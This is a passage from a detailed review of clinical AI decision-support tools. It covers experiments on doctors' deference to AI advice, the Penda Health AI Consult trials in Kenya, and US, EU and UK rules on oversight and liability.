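The doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

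| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Doctors may have rated how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug increased their chance of recovery. To judge that increase, they needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but they saw few untreated patients because they followed the labels. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

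Having too few untreated patients for comparison can't fully explain the doctors' ratings of the drug. In the second experiment, the average doctor left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw about 13 of them recover, and still rated the drug at 47.

These doctors often missed that recovery after a recommended treatment is poor evidence for the recommendation if most patients would have recovered anyway. This matters for treatment already under way, because a doctor who has watched a patient on a drug seems well placed to correct the software.

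The experiments don't show that AI was the cause, because they had no comparison group of doctors who worked without labels or received them from another source, such as a guideline. The same team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, without describing the labels as coming from AI, so any label that looks official may have this effect. The doctors knew nothing else about their patients, and nobody had told them that the labels might be unreliable, so it was reasonable to trust the labels at first, though less so after 60 patients.

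Doctors' attitudes to AI made no significant difference, so a hospital probably can't identify its most vulnerable staff by asking how much they trust AI. In an interview for DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Viñas recommends training in critical thinking, but neither experiment tested such training.

### When explanations make bad advice more persuasive

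Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that explanations can make users less likely to spot mistakes, although developers often add them for the opposite purpose. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. The study concerns diagnosis from skin photographs, not changes to treatment, so it is only indirect evidence about dosing advice.

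In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether 12 photographs each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The model was right about 10 of the photographs and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays, and compared their accuracy with and without the model's help:

| What participants saw | Change when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
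|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the model's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made participants more likely to follow the model whether or not it was right. Participants still gained more overall from the explanations than from the bare prediction (7.7 points compared with 4.8), because the model was right five times out of six. If these effects held for a weaker model, the bare prediction would be the better choice below about 58% accuracy.

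In a second experiment with a harder task, 153 primary care doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The model's help raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone seemed to help most and the written explanation least, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protected them.

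That conclusion is too strong. Doctors who get only 11.5% of diagnoses right already score so low that their accuracy could fall only slightly. A doctor who replaced her own wrong answer with the model's wrong answer would be following bad advice, but her accuracy would stay the same.

The study's measure of deference has a similar flaw. Participants counted as "deferential" if they got wrong every photograph that the model got wrong. With two such photographs and an 11.5% chance of getting each one right, a doctor who ignored the model would have about a 78% chance of counting as deferential. Medical students scored as more deferential than doctors, as did people who did worse without help compared with those who did better, but less skilled participants would tend to score that way even if nobody followed the model.

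### How much experience protects

An earlier experiment is better evidence on experience, because wrong advice could cause more errors in it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced readers, but it still dropped from 82% to 46%.

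The size of the effect is partly due to a design meant to mislead people, but the pattern fits the insulin experiment, in which wrong explanations harmed junior clinicians most. Deference also tends to increase when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A senior doctor may therefore be no safer than a junior one if neither can check a recommendation well.

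Explanations may still sometimes help experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

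The figures reported by Spitzer and colleagues don't support their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases compared with 75%), which may explain part of the gain. An analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where all three kinds of output were right or all were wrong.

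The ranked list was more worrying, because radiologists repeated its first diagnosis 80% of the time when that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. The list's first choice was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step version, so the percentages come from partly different patients. Even so, a list of five possibilities may look so thorough that doctors don't consider others.

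*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Hospitals should therefore test whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to give their own answer first or to see the model's advice first. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. The 153 doctors were spread over eight groups, so that is a difference of about four people, and the measure of deference already has problems.

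The researchers nevertheless recommend asking clinicians for their own answer first, which seems sensible, though the evidence is thin. In the intensive care simulation, doctors chose their own doses before seeing the software's, and most of them caught the unsafe ones. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, doctors saw the label first and mostly followed it. But the two tasks were so different that the order may have had little to do with the difference in results.

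Asking first also records what the doctor would have done without the software. Hospitals could then distinguish advice that changed a decision from advice that agreed with it, which they can't do from an acceptance rate. But asking adds work to every case, including the easy ones, so it may be worth doing only when a wrong change would be dangerous.

There is even less evidence on whether displaying the model's confidence helps. Xu and colleagues showed it alongside the bare prediction but did not compare this with a display that omitted it. They also note that their instructions to the language model may have made its explanations sound more confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but the studies it reviewed did not test this. A displayed probability will mislead doctors who pay attention to it unless the model is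 well calibrated.

Written explanations seemed to help doctors judge when they were right. The correlation between primary care doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful if unsure doctors ask a colleague before changing a drug, but the experiment did not test what doctors would do when unsure.

### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

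Another approach is to hide unreliable predictions. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), Brown, Wrenn and colleagues trained a second model, the "auditor", to recognise predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the software showed only the others.

They tested this on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and from MIMIC-IV, a research database built from a Boston hospital's records. One task was to predict on arrival which patients would die or need intensive care. The other was to predict which patients would return within 30 days. These are the AUROCs, with the best of three auditors in the last column:

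| | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Every prediction shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Arrival, MIMIC | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Return, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Return, MIMIC | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions helped only where clinicians were better than the model, by preventing most of the damage its advice would have done. Where the model was better, hiding some of its predictions lost part of the benefit. The combination beat both the clinicians and the model only for return visits at Vanderbilt. A hospital would therefore need to know whether its clinicians or the model were better at a task before deciding whether to hide predictions. If its clinicians were clearly better, it could also choose not to use the model.

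Brown and colleagues took clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated their responses to advice, so no clinician took part in the test. The simulated clinicians followed the model only when it predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. In those cases, they always followed it for patients who were old, had several chronic conditions, took many drugs or had a severe complaint, and followed it 20% of the time for everyone else. Changing the 20% figure made little difference to the results, but the researchers did not test the other rules in the same way.

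Real doctors might also take a missing prediction as a sign that the patient is safe, much as some of the kidney specialists in Taiwan might leave a dose unchanged when they receive no recommendation. The same risk applies to COMPOSER's indeterminate sepsis cases, which trigger no alert. A message such as "no reliable prediction for this patient" would avoid the confusion but would give doctors one more thing to read.

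### Doctors who stop opening the tool

All these experiments showed doctors the advice, but in practice doctors may never look at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, an advice tool built on several large language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

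The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each hour on shift (95% interval 17% to 38%). For example, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames tiredness during shifts for the decline in use over the four weeks. But doctors start each new shift rested, so tiredness alone would not explain why use fell from one week to the next. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided the tool wasn't worth the time, which would have been reasonable because patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours with or without it. The decline within shifts could reflect tiredness, a growing queue or the kinds of task doctors do late in a shift.

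Doctors were more likely to open the tool for radiology consultations, which suggests that they saved it for decisions where they expected it to help. This may be sensible, but a doctor who doesn't open the tool at the end of a long shift, when she may be more likely to make a mistake, gets no warning about a wrong dose. An alert that interrupts her would reach her, but she may already be used to dismissing such alerts.

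Because of this decline, a trial that lasts only a week or two could overestimate how much a hospital will use a tool a few months later.

### From written cases to real patients

Vignettes are good for comparing designs, because every doctor sees the same patient and researchers control which advice is wrong. If one display misleads far more doctors than another in a well-designed experiment, a hospital has good reason to avoid it. Vignettes are much less useful for predicting how often doctors will follow advice on a ward. Doctors in Shanghai adopted nearly all the insulin doses that software proposed, while doctors in Boston overrode most of the blood pressure alerts. To predict both results, a vignette experiment would have had to reproduce the two workplaces.

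One reason is that a vignette usually forces an immediate decision. The Boston doctors often overrode an alert because they wanted to check something first, which a written case usually doesn't allow. An experiment may therefore count a doctor as following bad advice when on the ward she would have waited and found the mistake. But she also has more time and fewer interruptions in an experiment, which should make mistakes easier to spot. None of the studies described here measured which of these opposing biases is larger by testing the same doctors in both settings.

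Evidence from real consultations is still scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A program did little better than chance at telling those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without the chatbot, so the doctors were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale. But the notes would look just as similar if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and a comparison of averages could easily miss a few patients for whom they followed bad advice. To find those patients, researchers need to check individual decisions in routine care, as some have begun to do in Kenyan clinics.

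## A language model that checks treatment plans in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a health worker with about three years of training who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Since 2024, a program in the clinics' record system called AI Consult has sent the officers' notes to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, and given them its advice. Researchers have tested the program in a randomised trial and asked experts to judge whether officers were right to follow or ignore its most serious warnings.

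### When the software reads the notes

In the first version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Officers tended to use it when a case seemed difficult and skip it when the case looked familiar. This is a weakness, because an officer who is confident but wrong won't ask for help.

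*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Penda introduced in January 2025, which runs automatically. When an officer leaves an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or drugs, the software sends the model everything she has entered so far, along with a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of how to grade problems. The model replies with a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

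| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that she can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A window that she must acknowledge before continuing |

The officer makes the final decision. After a red alert, she can leave the plan as it is or change it, in which case the software checks it again.

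Penda first tried checking the plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often already explained the treatment to the patient, and changing it was awkward. An earlier check avoids this problem, but the model then works from unfinished notes.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She received a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and says it is rarely wrong.

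### The rollout before the trial

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in the background without showing alerts. Korom and colleagues then had 108 doctors rate the notes from 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

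From March onwards, the group with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error. Their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one, but it makes the error rates unreliable.

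The colours did partly track treatment errors. Raters found an error in the treatment in 68% of visits where the software's final colour for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. An officer who takes a green tick to mean the treatment is right would therefore be wrong about a third of the time, by the raters' standard.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached officers, and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. In the first month, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could easily have been chance, so the coaching was probably an important part of the later improvement.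 However, officers who know that managers are counting unresolved alerts have a reason to follow the tool's advice even when it is wrong.

One baby in the group with the tool died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but nobody could establish whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

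The study didn't establish whether the tool helped patients feel better. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial designed to measure the effect on patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version between April and July 2025, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit.

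Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two doctors from an independent panel of six judged each possible failure without knowing which group the officer was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which means no difference, the trial did not show a benefit.

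The panel attributed none of the hospital admissions or deaths to the tool. With 4,693 patients in that group, this rules out only serious harms that affect more than about one in 1,600 patients.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

News reports gave different impressions of the trial. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) gives the raw rates of treatment failure, which were 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Michigan Public instead describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures".

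The results can point in opposite directions because the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the group with the tool would have more failures overall even if the tool helped everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

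| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 33 of 1,100 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 11 of 1,100 fail (1.0%) |
| Total | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a quarter in both clinics, but this doesn't show in the combined totals. The same can happen when doctors give a drug mostly to sicker patients. The trial's adjustment largely removes this problem by comparing officers within the same clinic. It also reduces the influence of a single busy officer whose patients do unusually badly.

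The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it depends more on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues don't list failures by clinic, so readers can't check whether failure rates differed as this explanation requires. Some comparisons within clinics were also very uneven. At Kawangware, 24 patients saw an officer without the tool and 329 saw one with it.

The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the clinics averaged only about 12 failures each and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall result.

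### Better-rated plans but similar prescriptions

The expert panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool (95% interval 1.25 to 2.34). If 70% of plans were sound without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise the share to 80%. When epocrates describes officers with the tool as about 70% more likely to record a sound plan, it confuses odds with probability.

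The prescribing measures did not show a similar improvement:

| | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including none if none was needed | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
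| Patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure who started treatment | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |

These groups are small, so the tool could have made prescribing considerably better or worse without the trial detecting it. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics rather than prescribing fewer.

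Better notes may also explain some of the higher ratings. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a plan could look more thorough even if the patient received the same drugs.

A Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), tested for this problem more directly. Health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined the same patient and later judged both versions without knowing which was which. Other doctors judged a sample of the plans from the written notes alone.

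The doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but those who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, even though the health workers had changed their prescribing for 54% of patients. The workers had less training than Kenyan clinical officers, and their plans were never used to treat anyone, so the result may not apply to Penda. But the Kenyan panel didn't examine the patients either, so the panel's higher ratings are fairly weak evidence that patients received better treatment.

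### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The Kenyan panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in 28.4% of cases.

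This looks like evidence that officers were usually wrong to override the tool, but most of the decisions that experts criticised were not outright refusals. The counts in the trial's flow diagram separate the three responses:

| Officer's response | Justified | Not justified | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 92% |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 15% |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 | 8% |

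Partial compliance accounts for 68% of the unjustified decisions and refusal for 30%. An officer who partly complied could have left out a minor step or a crucial one. If an alert recommends a malaria test, a repeat temperature reading and stopping an antibiotic, an officer who skips only the temperature reading has probably dealt with the danger, but one who only repeats the reading has not. The experts evidently thought that officers usually left out something important, but Agweyu and colleagues don't report what it was.

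Officers seem to have rarely accepted bad advice in full, since the experts criticised only 15 of the 195 decisions to follow the model's advice completely. But officers may not have been good at rejecting bad advice. If the experts considered every refusal of unsafe or inappropriate advice justified, officers refused at most 18 of the 42 such recommendations outright and followed at least 24 in whole or in part.

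An earlier review of the button version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), seemed to show a worse problem. In the 1,469 visits from 2024 that doctors examined, officers adopted harmful advice at least partly in 67 of 115 cases (58%) but acted on only 22% of beneficial advice.

That comparison probably makes officers look worse than they were. In most of the cases with major safety concerns, the researchers found that the model had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who changed nothing could then be counted as following harmful advice, but was counted as ignoring good advice if the model had correctly objected to a dangerous plan. Officers made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits, so much of the gap may come from their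 tendency not to change their plans.

The Nigerian health workers also had trouble telling good advice from bad. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

### When an officer may have had a good reason

Some decisions that looked wrong to the experts may have been sensible in the clinic. The recommended drug may have been out of stock, or the patient may not have been able to pay for the test. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician asked for advice that reflected locally available drugs. Another complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

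An expert reading the notes can recognise a good reason only if the officer wrote it down. In the safety review of the button version, 78% of records mentioned no constraint that would have required different advice. Some of those patients probably had such a constraint, but nobody recorded it.

Missing drugs and tests are unlikely to explain most of the 214 refusals that experts criticised. Penda's clinics are fairly well supplied, and during the rollout the company adjusted the tool to stop it recommending tests the clinics didn't have. Shortages may explain more of the partial compliance, since an officer might follow all the advice they could that day.

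The experts' opinion of the advice may also have influenced their opinion of the officer. A doctor who has just rated a recommendation as appropriate will tend to see a refusal as a mistake. In a fairer test, experts would judge the officer's plan before seeing the advice. Officers could also choose a reason from a short list when they leave a red alert unresolved, which would help show whether a drug was missing or the officer disagreed with the advice.

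Many of the refusals were probably still mistakes, because the panel found so little of the advice unsafe. But the true share of unjustified decisions is probably lower than the published 71.6%.

### Why better plans might not reduce failures within 14 days

Most patients with a cold or a mild stomach infection recover whatever the officer prescribes, so a better plan can help only a few patients. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. If the tool improved the plan for 10 of every 100 patients and cut their risk of failure from 4% to 2%, the overall failure rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, far too little for this trial to detect.

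Some improvements in care could increase the number of recorded failures. In the rollout study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. An antibiotic may reassure patients who don't need it. If an officer follows the tool's advice and withholds it, a dissatisfied patient may be more likely to return with the same symptoms, which the trial could count as a failure.

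The comparison group may also have benefited from earlier use of the tool. The button version had been available at all 16 clinics in 2024, and the trial began four days after the rollout of the automatic version ended. During that rollout, officers with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for officers without the tool stayed between 45% and 50%. If some of the officers who had used the tool were later in the trial's comparison group, what they had learned would have narrowed the difference between the trial groups.

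The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, although coaching had seemed important in the rollout. A model newer than GPT-4o might give better advice, but the advice would help only if officers acted on it.

### How large and how long a trial would need to be

Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They say that failures were rarer than expected, but the comparison group's rate of 2.0% was what they had assumed in their sample size calculation. The more important problem was that they had planned for too large an effect, because halving failures was a very optimistic goal for software that gives advice.

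An odds ratio of 0.77 would lower a failure rate of 2.0% to about 1.5%. A rough calculation based on the trial's planning assumptions suggests that researchers would need about 40,000 patients and 440 officers for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Adding patients for the same 103 officers would not be enough, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. That number seems to fit a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths better than one measuring treatment failures. Only 0.3% to 0.4% of patients in the trial were admitted or died, and according to the article, detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

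Fourteen days is long enough to see whether most infections clear up, but too short to judge treatment for high blood pressure or diabetes. The trial also provides little evidence about these conditions because of the patients it included. About 60% had a fever or infection, 5.3% had a cardiovascular diagnosis, and only 1.5% were over 55. The researchers excluded planned visits for non-acute care, and the rollout study had excluded patients in Penda's blood pressure programme.

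AI Consult has therefore mostly checked new plans for new illnesses. The button version sent the model only data from the current visit, and the automatic version seems to work similarly. Without earlier readings and doses, this data doesn't show whether a patient's blood pressure is falling on the current drug or has stayed high for months.

A trial of long-term treatment could give the model that history and measure blood pressure after six months or a year. Such a trial could be much smaller than one that counts treatment failures, because few patients have a treatment failure but all have a blood pressure reading. If blood pressure had a standard deviation of 15 mm Hg between patients, a trial of about 1,200 patients could detect an average difference of 3 mm Hg, roughly the benefit found in the Boston trial of blood pressure alerts.

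## Law, liability and prescription renewals without a doctor's sign-off

Nearly all the software described so far leaves the final treatment decision to a clinician. Clinical officers in Nairobi, for example, could ignore AI Consult's warnings. The law depends heavily on clinicians keeping that control. Regulators set looser requirements for software that advises a professional than for software that acts alone, and when a patient is harmed, the professional is usually the easiest person to sue. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that is meant to lead to software renewing prescriptions without a clinician's prior approval.

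### When American law treats advice as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. Congress exempted some decision-support software in December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

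1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

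Software that meets all four criteria is "non-device" decision support and is not regulated as a device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

The fourth condition is the hardest for machine learning to meet, because nobody can follow a neural network's calculation by reading it. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. This information helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but it is much less useful for treating a single patient, because a doctor who knows how a model was tested still can't tell whether the dose it recommends for that patient is wrong.

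The condition also concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they actually do. In the British antibiotic experiment, clinicians opened the model's explanations 9% of the time. In the simulated intensive care ward, the explanations were the same whether the dose was safe or dangerous. A product could probably meet the legal condition and still do little to help a doctor catch an error.

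Software that gives urgent advice is less likely to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how quickly the clinician has to decide, and how automated the software is, when judging whether she can really review the advice. A sepsis alert is therefore more likely to count as a device than software that recommends a monthly anaemia dose. That seems right, since a kidney specialist can look through three months of blood results before signing, while an emergency nurse may have only minutes.

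The FDA's new guidance is less strict about software that offers one recommendation instead of a list. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the agency will not enforce its device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. Dosing tools may not always benefit, because doctors can often defend several different doses for the same patient.

### Disclosure, discrimination and human oversight

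To check a predictive tool, a hospital needs information from the developer. From January 2025, a US federal rule required certified record systems to let users see details such as what data a predictive tool was trained on and how it had been tested. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping that requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation.

A separate rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans discrimination through patient care decision tools. From May 2025, it required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The Veterans Health Administration's opioid model predicted less well for women and non-white veterans. A model can have that flaw without using sex or race as inputs,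 so checking the inputs isn't enough.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk. The requirement was due to apply to them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until August 2028.

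Article 14 comes closest of these rules to a right to override, but it mainly governs how the system is built. A hospital could buy software that lets staff override it and still discipline a nurse for doing so. None of the rules described here would clearly have protected the Californian nurse who feared discipline if she wrongly rejected a sepsis alert.

Britain relies more on guidance. According to *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), NHS England has told hospitals that a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for a decision made with AI support.

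### Four ways a decision can go wrong

To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused harm. Software advice changes the evidence more than it changes the test. For a doctor in ordinary practice, the four combinations look roughly like this:

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor overrides the advice |
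|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Harm is less likely. If it happens anyway, the advice helps her defence. | Harm is more likely, and the record shows that she rejected a correct warning or dose. |
| Advice was wrong | Harm is more likely. She may be liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error. | Harm is less likely. If it happens anyway, she has to explain why she rejected the advice. |

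"Right" here means right on the information available at the time, since a patient can bleed after a sound dose and may come to no harm after a reckless one. The record also makes an override easier to criticise than the same decision made without software, because a lawyer can point to the exact moment when the doctor dismissed the advice.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how ordinary people judge these situations. Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less liable than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not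 similarly reduce the doctor's liability in participants' eyes.

The experiment is only a rough guide to trials, because participants read a short scenario alone, while a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the case. It also compared standard advice with unusual advice, rather than correct advice with incorrect advice. But it suggests that following standard practice may protect a doctor less than she expects if she departs from the software's advice.

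Doctors could be pushed towards worse decisions if they are more likely to lose a claim after overriding the software than after following it. In an invented example, a doctor thinks her own plan carries a 6% chance of serious harm and the software's plan 8%. If one in 20 harmed patients would win a claim against her after she followed the advice, and one in eight after she overrode it, her chance of losing a claim is 0.4% if she follows and 0.75% if she overrides. She could nearly halve her legal risk by choosing the plan that she expects to seriously harm two more patients in every 100. This differs from automation bias because she would be following advice she believed was wrong, and better explanations of the advice wouldn't fix it.

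### The clinician as a "liability sink"

Lawton and colleagues call the clinician in this position a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. She absorbs the blame for a system that she did not design and can't fully check. She may not know, for example, that a diabetes model is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared this potential liability as an interest.

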